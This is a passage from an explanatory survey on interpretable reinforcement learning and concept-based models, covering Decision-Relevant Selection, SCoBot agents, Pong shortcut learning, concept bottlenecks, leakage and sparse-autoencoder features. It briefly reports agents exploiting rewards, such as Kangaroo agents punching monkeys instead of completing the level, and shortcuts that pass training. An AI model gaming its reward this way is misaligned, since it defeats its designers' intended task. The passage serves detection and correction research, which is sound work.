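A concept is decision-relevant if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions. To measure how serious a confusion is, Raman and colleagues define the distance between two states as the largest gap in the value of any action:

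D(s, s′) = max over a of |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|.

The *abstraction error* of a set of concepts is the largest distance between any two states that have the same concept values. It is the ε in the bound on lost return, so the guarantee and its weakness both apply to DRS.

Their small example has four positions, 1 to 4, arranged in a ring. At each step the agent moves left, moves right or stays. It earns 1 for acting in position 1 or 3 and nothing in position 2 or 4. The designer can give it only one of two concepts, "position is even" or "position is divisible by 3". The published averages match a γ of 0.9, which gives these returns:

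| Starting position | Best possible | Using "even" | Using "divisible by 3" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Average | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.1 |

With "even" as its state variable, the agent stays on odd positions and moves off even ones, which is optimal. With "divisible by 3", it recognises position 3 but must take the same action in the other three. Its best option is to keep moving right until it reaches position 3. If it starts at position 1, it leaves a position where it could have earned 1 at every step.

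The example also shows how loose the bound can be. Staying is worth 10 in position 1 and 8.1 in position 2, so the abstraction error of "divisible by 3" is 1.9. The bound on the loss is then 380, but the largest actual loss is 0.9.

To use DRS, a designer needs an agent already trained without concepts. DRS runs this agent, estimates its action values and calculates the distances between the states it visits. An optimiser then searches for the set of at most k concepts that minimises the total distance between states for which the concepts give identical answers. The set must also separate at least 75% of the pairs of states in which the trained agent chose different actions, or slightly fewer if no set reaches 75%.

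Raman and colleagues prove that a stricter version, which separates pairs of states in order of distance, finds the lowest possible abstraction error. They left this ordering rule out of their experiments because it was too restrictive and made some agents worse, so the proof doesn't cover the version they tested.

Another version, DRS-log, allows for mistakes by the concept predictor. If two states differ on a concept and the predictor is right with probability δ each time, its two answers differ with probability

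δ² + (1 − δ)².

This is 90.5% for a predictor with 95% accuracy but 74.5% for one with 85% accuracy. DRS-log can therefore favour concepts that the predictor recognises reliably.

### Results in five environments

Raman and colleagues compared DRS with three simpler ways of choosing concepts: at random, by how much their answers varied, and with a greedy method that favours concepts linked to differences in action values. Each agent received a quarter of the candidate concepts. The table shows how much reward DRS agents earned compared with the best alternative.

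| Environment | With exact concept values | With predicted concept values |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 159% more | At least 58% more |
| MiniGrid (finding a key and opening a door) | 28% more | Best or near-best |
| Pong (video game) | Poor; did not beat the best alternative | Best or near-best |
| Boxing (video game) | 5% more | Best or near-best |
| Glucose (insulin doses for a simulated patient) | 44% more | Not tested separately, because the predictor made no errors |

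The large gain in CartPole is partly due to the alternatives' low scores. Scores ran from 0 to 100, so if DRS scored 159% more than the best alternative, that alternative scored at most 39. The gain in Boxing is only 5%, but the results as a whole favour DRS, especially in CartPole and MiniGrid.

In Pong, DRS did badly with exact concept values but well when a neural network had to predict them. Raman and colleagues suggest that the concepts DRS selected may allow better use of uncertainty. A possible reason is that the predictor passed its raw scores to the policy instead of rounding them to yes or no. If the raw score for "ball above the middle" rises as the ball gets higher, the policy received more information than the concept's name implies. A person who read the inputs as yes-or-no answers would then miss part of what the agent used.

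DRS also selected the same 112 of 312 concepts that earlier researchers had picked by hand for a dataset of bird photographs. The method that picks the most variable concepts did too, so this result is weak evidence for decision relevance in particular.

The team also simulated a person who corrects half of the predictor's concepts while the agent is running. With these corrections, agents using DRS received 87% more reward than agents using the best alternative in MiniGrid and 40% more in CartPole, but only 4% more in Pong and 0.5% more in Boxing. The simulated person never made a mistake, so corrections from real people might help less.

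### Human choices that remain

DRS can choose only from the candidates people give it. In these experiments, people decided which measurements to use and where to cut them. CartPole had 12 candidates, with two thresholds each for the cart's position and the pole's angle and four for each velocity. The glucose thresholds were also hand-picked. This binning can hide differences within a bin, as it did for years at address. DRS can't add a threshold where the best action changes if nobody has supplied one there.

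The agents in these tests are also not fully interpretable. Saulières, who reviewed more than 250 papers, distinguishes work on making policies readable from work on making the agent's environment readable. The concept-based agents have readable inputs, but their policies are small neural networks. For CartPole, when the concept values are exact, the whole policy can be written as a table of eight rows, because three yes-or-no concepts have at most eight combinations. Pong had 228 candidate concepts, and 200,000 steps of play produced 1,951 different combinations of their values. Selecting a quarter of the concepts may reduce that number, but the table could still be far too long to read.

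### What an inspector may need

DRS selects concepts that help an agent earn reward, but a person checking the agent may need different ones. In the four-position ring, "position is even" is the better concept for the agent, but a person can't use it to tell whether the agent has settled in position 1 or position 3. If position 3 were next to a fire exit, a safety inspector would mainly want to know whether the agent had settled there.

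The concepts DRS selected in MiniGrid are a more realistic example. On average, it kept three of the four concepts for the direction the agent was facing, but none of the five for the key's horizontal position or the five for the door's. The agent did well without them, but an inspector who wanted to know whether it heads for the key or follows a route that usually passes it would need the key's full position. Similarly, checking whether a Pong agent tracks its opponent's paddle instead of the ball requires concepts for both, even if dropping one barely changes the score.

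In the glucose simulator, an agent might give no insulin because the patient's blood glucose is already low or because an earlier dose is still working. A doctor reviewing the decision would want to know which reason applied. DRS may separate the two cases, because it compares the values of all the actions and a mistaken dose could be more dangerous in one case than the other. But if the values are close and k is small, it may group the cases together.

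DRS also measures relevance only in states that the trained agent visits. A competent agent seldom gets into emergencies, so a concept that matters only in an emergency may look irrelevant. A designer could reserve a few of the k places for concepts that an inspector has asked for and let DRS fill the rest, though this would reduce the agent's reward somewhat.

Another approach is to start from the inspector's question. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) ask the designer to state a property, such as an electric taxi not running out of battery. Their method then groups states that meet or violate the property for the same reasons, where a reason is a minimal set of conditions on the features that guarantees the outcome.

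Their taxi moves around a three-by-three grid, and its state consists of two coordinates, the battery level and the passenger's status. The method produces one group with the conditions

battery ≥ 1, x ≥ 2, y ≥ 2,

which describe a taxi at the charging station with some charge left. A person can see from the conditions why these states are safe. The passenger's status has no effect on whether the battery runs out, so the method drops it. That makes the vocabulary useless for checking whether the taxi delivers its passenger, and an inspector with that question would have to run the method again with a different property.

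The method is also slow because it has to analyse the whole environment before simplifying it. Schmidt and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for the hardest step. They found that reasons from a small version of an environment often carry over to a larger one, which reduces the time needed. The designer still needs a complete model of the environment with named variables. Such a model may exist for a simulated taxi, but it is much harder to build for a robot in a busy hospital.

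## Checking whether the vocabulary can express what an agent does

An inspector can ask for a concept only after thinking of the fault it might reveal. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports a fault in a Pong agent that nobody was looking for. The researchers could see it in the agent because the vocabulary included the feature behind it.

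### From objects to a decision tree

Their agents, called SCoBots, choose each action in three steps. An object extractor first turns the latest screen images into a list of objects, each with properties such as its type, position, previous position, size and colour. Human-written formulas then compute relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one of them. Finally, a decision tree uses the relations and, where the designer allows it, the original properties to pick an action. In the notation f(φ(x)), the first two steps are φ and the tree is f.

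Neural networks are easier to train by trial and error than trees, so the team first trained a small network on the relations and then fitted a tree to imitate it. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) warn in *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that such trees often have to be deep to match a network. A person may therefore be able to follow any one decision but not the whole tree.

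Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots on nine Atari games and compared them with ordinary deep agents, which are neural networks that learn from raw images. In Pong, the first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the margin. SCoBots averaged 17.2 and the deep agents 16.4, while an agent moving at random gets −20.7. SCoBots also matched or beat the deep agents in seven of the other eight games and were only slightly behind in Freeway, so using named features hardly lowered their scores.

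### A Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

When the team traced one of the SCoBot's Pong moves through its decision tree, they found that the move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles and very little on the ball, which a good player watches.

This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down after the ball, with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the correlation between their heights was 0.996. Someone who knew only the opponent's height could therefore predict the ball's height with a typical error of

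√(1 − 0.996²) = 0.089

times the ball's own standard deviation. If the ball's height is spread evenly over 156 pixels, the range in which the agent's paddle moves, that error is about 4 pixels. The paddle is 16 pixels tall, so it will usually still hit the ball. Delfosse and colleagues add that the ball flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

In training, an agent that followed the ball earned nearly the same rewards as one that followed the opponent, just as the scorecards that used two credit agencies' counts of late payments were nearly indistinguishable on past cases. To tell the two agents apart, the team made one version of the game in which the opponent played as usual but was invisible, and another in which it stopped moving after returning the ball. When the opponent was invisible, both SCoBots and deep agents fell to the level of random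 play.

The "lazy" opponent is a better test for deep agents than the invisible one. An agent that learns from images might fail against an invisible opponent simply because it has never seen a screen with a paddle missing, whereas a lazy opponent always looks normal and is only in an unusual place.

Importance maps, a standard tool for inspecting deep agents, highlight the parts of an image that most affect a decision. For Pong, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected for a sensible player. They correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they did not show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

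To repair the SCoBot, the team removed the opponent from its list of objects and trained it again. The new agent averaged 17.5 in the ordinary game and could also play against an invisible opponent. It won with steep shots, which are hard to return. The team also trained agents with the opponent still in the vocabulary but with extra reward for staying level with the ball. These agents didn't rely on the opponent either.

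### What an early deletion would have hidden

If a designer had decided in advance that only the ball matters and left the opponent out, the first SCoBot would have been safer without scoring lower. But its tree would have contained nothing suspicious, and nobody had reason to doubt the deep agents from their importance maps, so the fault in those agents could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

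As with asthma in the pneumonia model, it is safer to remove a doubtful feature only after examining a model that includes it. For agents, this means training at least two, and the first must never control anything important.

The tree was direct evidence only about the SCoBot. It gave the team an idea of what to test in deep agents, which might have learned a different shortcut. If a deep agent had relied on something the object extractor discards, such as a faint pattern in the background, no SCoBot could have learned the same shortcut, so no tree would have shown it.

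Named features also helped the team correct faults caused by the reward. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to a captive baby kangaroo, but agents earned more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. The team used the objects' positions to write an extra reward for progress towards the baby, and the agents then completed the level. In Skiing, rewards for speed and for approaching the flags raised the average score from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player.

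### Relations that a tree cannot easily build

A vocabulary can contain all the necessary information and still be unable to express a policy in a readable form. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations between objects and kept only the objects' properties, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but neural networks did noticeably worse in only one, Seaquest. A network can calculate a distance by subtracting one position from another, whereas a condition in a tree only compares one feature with a fixed number.

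A decision tree can express the rule "move up if the ball is higher than the paddle" with one condition if the difference in height is a feature. If the two heights are separate features, each with n possible values, the tree needs many more conditions. Each end point of the tree then covers a rectangular block of height combinations. A block that contained two of the n combinations with equal heights would also contain one in which the ball is higher, so each of the n needs its own end point. The n − 1 combinations in which the ball is exactly one step higher also need separate end points, for a similar reason. The tree therefore has at least 2n − 1 end points and 2n − 2 conditions, which is 14 conditions for 8 heights and 310 for 156.

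Delfosse and colleagues admit several limits. Their extractor read the objects from the game's memory, so it was nearly perfect. When they simulated a weaker one that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo, but they ran this test with neural networks instead of trees. People must also know which features are relevant to each game. Colour is irrelevant in Pong, but in Ms. Pac-Man it distinguishes the dangerous ghosts from the harmless ones. And a list of objects doesn't describe a maze, so an agent that must navigate around walls needs further concepts.

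An agent may score well despite a gap like this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) trained agents on images that showed only the objects. In Riverraid, where a jet flies along a river, this removed the river. These agents still scored about 8,000, as well as an agent that saw the full image, because an agent can learn the river's usual course by playing. When the team changed the river's shape, the score fell to between 2,700 and 2,900 for agents that couldn't see it, but only to about 6,700 for the agent that could.

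### Later tests of object-based agents

A *shortcut* is a habit of relying on a cue that merely accompanied the right one during training. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for shortcuts by making Atari games simpler, for example by stopping all the cars on a road that the player has to cross. About 130 people practised on the original games and then tried one altered version each. Their average score was higher on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain a large drop in an agent's score.

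The fault is common among deep agents but not universal. Six kinds of deep agent played Pong against the lazy opponent. Five fell from scores between 5 and 20 in the ordinary game to scores between −13 and −18, while the sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6.

Across all the games, SCoBots lost about 20% of their performance, less than any other kind of agent. Colour changes barely affected object-based agents, but most changes to how a game worked still caused large drops, so named objects reduce the problem but don't solve it.

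Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues dispute that an agent needs named features to avoid the Pong shortcut at all. They trained agents on six kinds of input and gave these average scores:

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent | Invisible opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21 | −4.4 | Not reported |
| Objects as they appear, background removed | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Plain boxes in place of objects | 21 | 11.3 | 21 |
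| Boxes shaded by type of object | 21 | 8.3 | 21 |
| A separate image for each type of object | 21 | 12.4 | 21 |
| List of object properties, such as coordinates | 21 | −21 | −20.9 |

The agent with the list of properties had the most readable inputs but did worst, losing every point to the lazy opponent. The team's explanation is that the image-based networks analyse small neighbouring areas together, which favours the ball because it touches the paddle. In a list of numbers, the ball's height and the opponent's height are equally easy to use.

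These results are good evidence that an agent can avoid the shortcut without named features. But all six policies are neural networks, so the results don't give an inspector a way to find the next shortcut. The agent with the list of properties probably had the same fault as the first SCoBot, but without a tree to inspect, somebody had to alter the game to find it.

In *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model*, Dillies, Blüml and colleagues (2025) agree that naming the objects doesn't break the correlation between the ball and the opponent. They propose giving agents a causal model of the game, and built a program that derives one from recorded play and the game's memory. In Pong, the program made a mistake similar to the agents'. It used the ball's vertical speed as the opponent's speed, because the two nearly always match and that rule is simpler than the true one. The team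 suggests letting the program change the ball's speed and check whether this directly changes the opponent's movement.

Changing one thing while holding another fixed also works outside games. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes robots that learn to perform task A when one irrelevant visual cue is present and task B when another is. A tester then combines the instruction for A with the cue for B. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of these trials in which the robot attempts B. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to search the web for factual questions and to run code for mathematics. The factual questions always came with a pair of answer tags. When researchers added the tags to a mathematics question, the agent searched the web. Both tests require the tester to already suspect a particular cue.

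### Testing a user's concepts against a decision

Sometimes the person who wants an explanation supplies the vocabulary. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) start with an agent that has a plan and a user who proposes a different one. Their program tries to explain, using the user's concepts, why the user's plan would fail or cost more. If it can't, it reports that the list of concepts is incomplete.

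The user supplies examples of each concept, and the program trains a classifier to recognise it. Suppose the user's plan fails because the action "move left" is impossible at some point. The program then does the following:

1. It lists every concept that is absent from the state where the action failed. Each could be a missing requirement.
2. It samples other states near the two plans and tries the action in them.
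3. Whenever the action succeeds, it crosses off every listed concept that is absent from that state, since the action evidently doesn't require it.
4. If a concept survives, the program offers it as the explanation. If none does, it reports that the vocabulary is insufficient.

In the game Montezuma's Revenge, for instance, a character can't walk left through a skull. Suppose the concepts absent when the move fails are "no skull on the left", "on a ladder" and "holding the key". The program then finds a state in which the character walks left with no skull there, without being on a ladder or holding the key. This rules out the last two concepts and leaves "no skull on the left", which is correct. If the user had never mentioned skulls, the list would now be empty and the program would prompt the user for more concepts.

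For a plan that is possible but expensive, the program looks for concepts that guarantee a high cost. It estimates the least that action a can cost when a set of concepts K is present:

minimum cost(K, a) = the lowest cost of a in any sampled state that has all the concepts in K.

The program adds these minimums over the steps of the user's plan, and it can give an explanation only if the total exceeds the cost of the agent's plan. Suppose the agent's plan costs 15, and the user's plan has eight steps that cost 1 each and one step that costs 10, pushing a box from a pink square. With the concept "on a pink square", the total is 18, so the program can explain the agent's choice. Without it, the sampled states that match the remaining concepts may include pushes from ordinary squares, which cost 1. If they do, the total is 9 and the program reports a gap in the vocabulary.

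Classifiers make mistakes, and a single error can cross off the right concept. In early runs on Montezuma's Revenge, this sometimes emptied the list and set off a false alarm. The final version therefore assigns each concept a probability. Apart from classifier errors, if a concept has a prior probability q of being a requirement and occurs in a share p of all states, then seeing it in one state where the action succeeds raises the probability to

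q / (q + p(1 − q)).

When q is 0.5, this is 0.83 for a concept found in 20% of states but only 0.51 for one found in 95%. A concept that is nearly always present will usually be there when the action succeeds, whether or not the action needs it.

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the program on four failed plans in Montezuma's Revenge and on variants of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They wrote ten concepts for each Montezuma screen themselves and collected the Sokoban concepts from students who had played it. The program found the correct concept in every case, but its confidence was only about 0.5 for some of the more common concepts. In a user study, 19 of 20 people preferred its explanation of a failed action to a plain statement that the action had failed. In a second study, people who received its explanations while playing Sokoban finished in 44 seconds on average, compared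 with 134 seconds for people who received importance maps.

None of these experiments withheld a concept that the explanation needed. They show that the program can find the right concept when the user has listed it, but not how reliably it detects that one is missing. It could fail to detect this if an irrelevant concept happened to be absent where the action failed and present in every sampled success. The program would then keep that concept and give a wrong explanation.

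The method's explanations also describe the task, and the agent may have acted for other reasons. In Pong, the explanation for moving up could be that moving down would miss the ball. This could be true even if the agent moved up only because its opponent did.

### Looking for identical features and different actions

A more direct check compares the vocabulary with the original agent's behaviour. Let π(s) be the action that agent takes in state s. If there are two states for which

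φ(s) = φ(s′) but π(s) ≠ π(s′),

then no readable policy f with those features can match the agent in both, because f must choose the same action twice. Alur and colleagues' pairs of patients with identical scores were a check of this kind on doctors. The check has to use the original agent, since a SCoBot's tree always acts the same way on the same features and would pass automatically.

A tester can record the original agent at work, group the recorded steps by their feature values and count the actions in each group. A readable policy does best if it copies the most common action in each group, so its agreement with the agent can't exceed

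(sum over groups of the count of the most common action) / (total number of steps).

A hypothetical record of a hospital delivery robot might look like this:

| Features | Steps | Robot waited | Robot drove on | Most that f can match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path clear | 500 | 5 | 495 | 495 |
| Path blocked | 300 | 295 | 5 | 295 |
| Path partly blocked | 200 | 130 | 70 | 130 |
| Total | 1,000 | 430 | 570 | 920 |

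No policy that uses only these features can match the robot more than 92% of the time, and 70 of the 80 unavoidable mismatches occur when the path is partly blocked. The next step is to check the original camera images for those mismatches. They might show that the robot waits for people but drives round trolleys, in which case the vocabulary needs a feature for people.

Some agents choose partly at random, so a tester should first replay the same state several times to see how much the action varies. The tester must also use the yes-or-no answers that a reader will see, not a classifier's raw scores, to avoid concept leakage. Some mismatches are harmless because both actions are about equally good, so the tester can tolerate a few, as Decision-Relevant Selection does.

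If the features include positions to the pixel, hardly any two states match exactly, so the check passes because it has almost nothing to compare. The tester can instead compare states that nearly match, or train two flexible models to predict the agent's actions, one from the features and one from the raw images. If the model that uses the images predicts clearly better on new states, the features probably leave out something the agent uses.

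The result also depends on which states the tester checks. Suppose the tester checks a deep Pong agent against a vocabulary that includes the ball and the agent's own paddle but not the opponent. In ordinary play, the opponent is nearly always in the same place whenever the ball is, so an agent that follows the opponent will act the same way in states with identical features, and the vocabulary will seem sufficient. Against a lazy opponent, the same ball and paddle positions occur with the opponent at many different heights. The agent will then act differently in states with identical features, and the tester will know that the vocabulary is missing something.

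## Letting a machine propose the features

People wrote most of the feature lists described so far. Even Decision-Relevant Selection needs a list of candidates, though Raman and colleagues say a language model can supply it. A machine could propose thousands of features, including some that no designer would think of. This would help a reader only if each feature's name matched what the feature measured.

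### Concept bottleneck models

Images such as X-rays and photographs don't come with ready-made features for a scorecard. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a neural network g gives each image x a score for every named concept, such as "bone spur". A second model f then predicts the answer from these scores alone, so the output is f(g(x)) and g serves as φ. Unlike the human-written formulas in SCoBots, g learns to recognise concepts from labelled examples.

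In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the design by grading arthritis in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists had labelled, and by identifying 200 species in 11,788 bird photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour. The bird labels contained many mistakes, so the team gave every bird of a species the same labels by majority vote. If most crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow was labelled as having them. A network can therefore get "black wings" right by recognising a crow, even in a photograph that hides the wings.

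The team trained the two parts in three ways. Independent training fits f to the true concept labels, and sequential training fits it to the scores from a finished g. Joint training fits both parts together by minimising

error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. On the birds, the joint model was wrong 19.9% of the time and the independent one 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knees, the joint model did slightly better than the ordinary one. A user can also correct a concept and see how the answer changes, which an ordinary network doesn't allow.

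### How a score can carry more than its name

Joint training did better on the birds because it lets the network adjust its concept scores to improve the answer. Suppose a model for knee X-rays has "bone spur" as its only concept, but arthritis counts as severe when a knee has both a bone spur and a narrow joint space. The network can learn to give spurs a lower score in knees with a normal joint space.

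| X-ray shows | Patients | Score for "bone spur" | Severe arthritis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spur and narrow joint space | 150 | 0.95 | Yes |
| Spur and normal joint space | 50 | 0.60 | No |
| No spur | 200 | 0.05 | No |

If f predicts severe arthritis for scores above 0.8, it is right about all 400 patients. The concept predictions are also perfect if a score of at least 0.5 counts as "spur present". But a model given only whether each patient had a spur could at best predict severe arthritis for all 200 who did, which is right for 350 patients, or 87.5%. The other 12.5 percentage points come from *leakage*, which here means information about the joint space that the network has put into the spur score.

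A radiologist who sees a score of 0.60 will probably think the network is unsure about the spur, when the score actually means "spur, normal joint space". If the radiologist confirms the spur by changing the score to 1, f switches to wrongly predicting severe arthritis, even though the radiologist only agreed with what the network had already detected.

*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) warns that the leaked information can also be a protected attribute. So f may have access to race or sex even if the list of concepts leaves them out.

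### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure leakage with mutual information, I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Their score for a single concept is

(I(concept score; answer) − I(true concept; answer)) / H(answer),

where H is the total uncertainty about the answer and a negative result counts as zero. In the knee example, the true concept removes 57.5% of the uncertainty and the network's score removes all of it, so the leakage is 0.425. A second measure compares pairs of concepts in a similar way, to find scores that carry information about other concepts.

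Ordinary accuracy can fail to reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both had 100% accuracy on the concepts and on the answer. The team then replaced every concept score with the true yes-or-no value. One model lost no accuracy, while the other's accuracy fell 67 percentage points below that of a final model trained on true values. Across eight datasets, the correlation between their leakage score and this kind of accuracy loss ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

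A low leakage score doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) calculated leakage scores for four designs. One scored close to zero only because it predicts straight from the image until someone corrects a concept. The team also used a simpler test, which replaces each concept score with the model's own answer rounded to yes or no. A model that uses only the named concepts should lose little or no accuracy. The knee model's accuracy would drop from 100% to 87.5%.

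The surest way to prevent leakage is to train f on true labels and then give it only rounded answers. This lowers accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, and Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that real lists nearly always are. With only 22 concepts for the bird task, a model without leakage identified 47.6% of birds correctly. Another model gave f 500 unnamed inputs in addition to the concepts, and its training penalised wrong answers when all the concepts were correct. It reached 73.3%, recognised the named concepts almost as well, and still improved when a user corrected them.

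Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of them, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starts. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that a partial explanation from an accurate model is better than an equally partial one from an inaccurate model. That is reasonable if the user mainly wants correct answers and a way to give the model hints. But 500 small weights can together matter more than the five largest, so the comparison doesn't show that the named concepts explain most of a decision. A builder who allows extra information should at least put it through separate unnamed inputs, as was done here, so that a reader can see how much of a prediction comes from them.

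### Asking a language model for the list

Labelling ten concepts costs about ten times as much as labelling one, so few datasets have concept labels. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and found that 72 used the same bird photographs. Many model builders now ask a language model to list useful features for each class, then score the images with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a phrase.

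The first list usually needs pruning. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) deletes phrases of more than 30 characters and those too similar to a phrase already on the list. On a dataset with 100 kinds of objects, this reduced the average number of concepts per class from 26.4 to 17.5. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) also deletes any phrase that contains the name of a class, since "looks like a crow" would reveal the class.

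The result partly depends on chance. *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) reports that repeating the process produced 4,380 concepts instead of 4,523. Accuracy hardly changed (71.89% instead of 71.95%), but the concepts and weights behind a decision could be quite different. As with other sets of equally good models, a builder can't use accuracy to choose between the explanations.

Accuracy also does not show that the names are right. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compared several models that used the same expert-written list of concepts and differed only in their labels. When the task was to find a red pill among computer-generated objects, the label-free model scored 0.96 on the answer but 0.31 on recognising the concepts. A model with human labels scored 0.99 on both. Labelling quality varied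 greatly by task. When the program Grounding DINO reported a concept, it was right about 97% of the time for bird photographs but only 18% of the time for the computer-generated objects.

### Missing and mislabelled concepts

Nobody knows the complete list of relevant concepts for photographs of real birds. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore invented two types of robots, Glorps and Drents, and wrote the rule that distinguishes them, which depends on features such as head shape and whether the feet are pointy or flat. Feet come in ten shapes, but the training pictures showed only six. One version of the model had the true concepts, including "pointy feet". Another had a separate concept for each of the six foot shapes, as a person might list them after looking at the training pictures.

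Four in ten test robots had an unfamiliar foot shape, so the second model's foot concepts were all false for them. Even after the researchers corrected its concepts, the model was right about only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others, because its list had no concept for the unfamiliar shape. The model with the true concepts was right about 91% of the robots with unfamiliar feet and 93% of the others.

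Three more elaborate designs that pass extra information from the image to f also failed to solve the problem. After perfect corrections, none outperformed an ordinary network, which reached 88%. In one design, a separate test could recover the shape of an unfamiliar foot from the internal scores with 99% accuracy. The scores contained the information, but in a form that the model's final part had never learned to use.

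The team then compared lists and labels from different sources. They corrected the concepts wherever this was likely to change the answer.

| Task | Source of concepts and labels | Accuracy before corrections | Accuracy after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | True concepts and labels | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Robots | List from training pictures, true labels | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| Robots | List from training pictures, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 53.6% |
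| Robots | List from a language model, CLIP labels | 72.7% | 64.1% |
| 25 bird species | Human labels | 39.6% | 70.6% |
| 25 bird species | CLIP labels | 84.8% | 44.5% |

With labels from CLIP, replacing the model's scores with the true values made it less accurate. In the third row, this lowered accuracy by 14.7 points on the robots involved, and replacing the scores with the model's own rounded answers lowered it by 11.3. Most of the loss therefore came from removing whatever else the scores contained. Some of it may have come from the replacement values, which were unusually high or low scores that f had seldom received together. The bird results go in the same direction, but they come from a single training run.

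Before any corrections, the bird model with CLIP labels was 84.8% accurate, while the one with human labels was 39.6% accurate. Someone choosing by accuracy would have picked the CLIP model, and its weights would have looked just as readable.

Newer models would probably label concepts more accurately than CLIP, but a model with high average accuracy can still do badly on a particular concept. On the first two lists, a language model and a simulated expert each got about 80% of the concepts right when correcting the robots' labels. The expert's corrections produced 42% of the gain that perfect corrections would have, while the language model's produced only 11%. The language model did no better than guessing on whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

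### Features from inside a network

A builder can also look for features that an accurate network has already learned. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity, a list of numbers a, as a combination of features with only a few active at once. It learns by minimising

‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of feature activations),

where â is its reconstruction of a. The first term penalises lost information, and the second penalises using many features. The full set of features is its *dictionary*.

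These features have no names. To name them, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, show GPT-4.1 ten images that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and ask for a short description. They call this description only a hypothesis, so they have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images for each concept and train a new concept layer on those labels. The final model uses these labelled concepts rather than the original features, which served only to suggest them. With the same limit on concepts per decision, this model was more accurate than earlier concept bottleneck models on a range of datasets.

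The dictionary can also have gaps, because a broad feature may split into narrow ones as the dictionary grows. In an example from *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a feature for punctuation marks becomes separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. A reader of the dictionary then won't find the general category, even if the original network uses it.

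A broad feature can also remain in the dictionary but stop responding to some of the cases it should cover, which researchers call *absorption*. Suppose a network represents an owl as "bird" plus "owl". A dictionary with one feature for each needs two activations of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. If the "owl" feature represents both parts, one activation gives the same reconstruction and the penalty is λ. The "bird" feature now stays off for owls, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't treat owls as birds. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger dictionaries. Those rates measure disagreement with categories that people chose, so a dictionary with a high rate may still describe the network correctly, but it would mislead someone who assumed that the "bird" feature responds to every bird.

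### Choices that remain in the pool, filter and labels

Machine-proposed features can cover thousands of possibilities with little effort, and they can include things a designer would dismiss. Someone listing concepts for Pong might leave out the opponent's paddle, but a dictionary from a trained agent might include it. De Santis and colleagues mention chess concepts that other researchers extracted from the program AlphaZero and then taught to grandmasters, and no expert could have listed those concepts in advance.

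Even when a machine proposes the features, people still decide where the candidates come from, which ones to delete and who labels the rest. Language models propose what people commonly write about a subject, and some of their suggestions, such as "spicy" or "loud", can't be seen in a picture. In tests of four image models, *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that general feature lists prepared in advance gave accuracies 2 to 3 points higher than lists from a language model. A sparse autoencoder can find only what its network learned from the data someone gave it.

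Filtering the proposed features can also remove ones that matter. A 30-character limit, for example, would delete "yellow patch only on the upper wing". De Santis and colleagues remove rarely active features as long as the network's average performance falls by no more than about 1%, even if those features matter in rare cases. *AnyBottle* (2026) keeps concepts that help a short list match an opaque model's output. Like Decision-Relevant Selection, it may drop a concept that only an inspector needs.

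The choices behind a machine-proposed feature list are harder to question than those behind a designer's list because they are spread across prompts, thresholds and labelling models. A builder can make them easier to check by publishing the deleted candidates with the final list and having people label a sample of images for each heavily weighted concept.

### What completeness scores measure

A builder with thousands of candidates needs to know when the list is long enough. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, define the completeness of a set of concepts as

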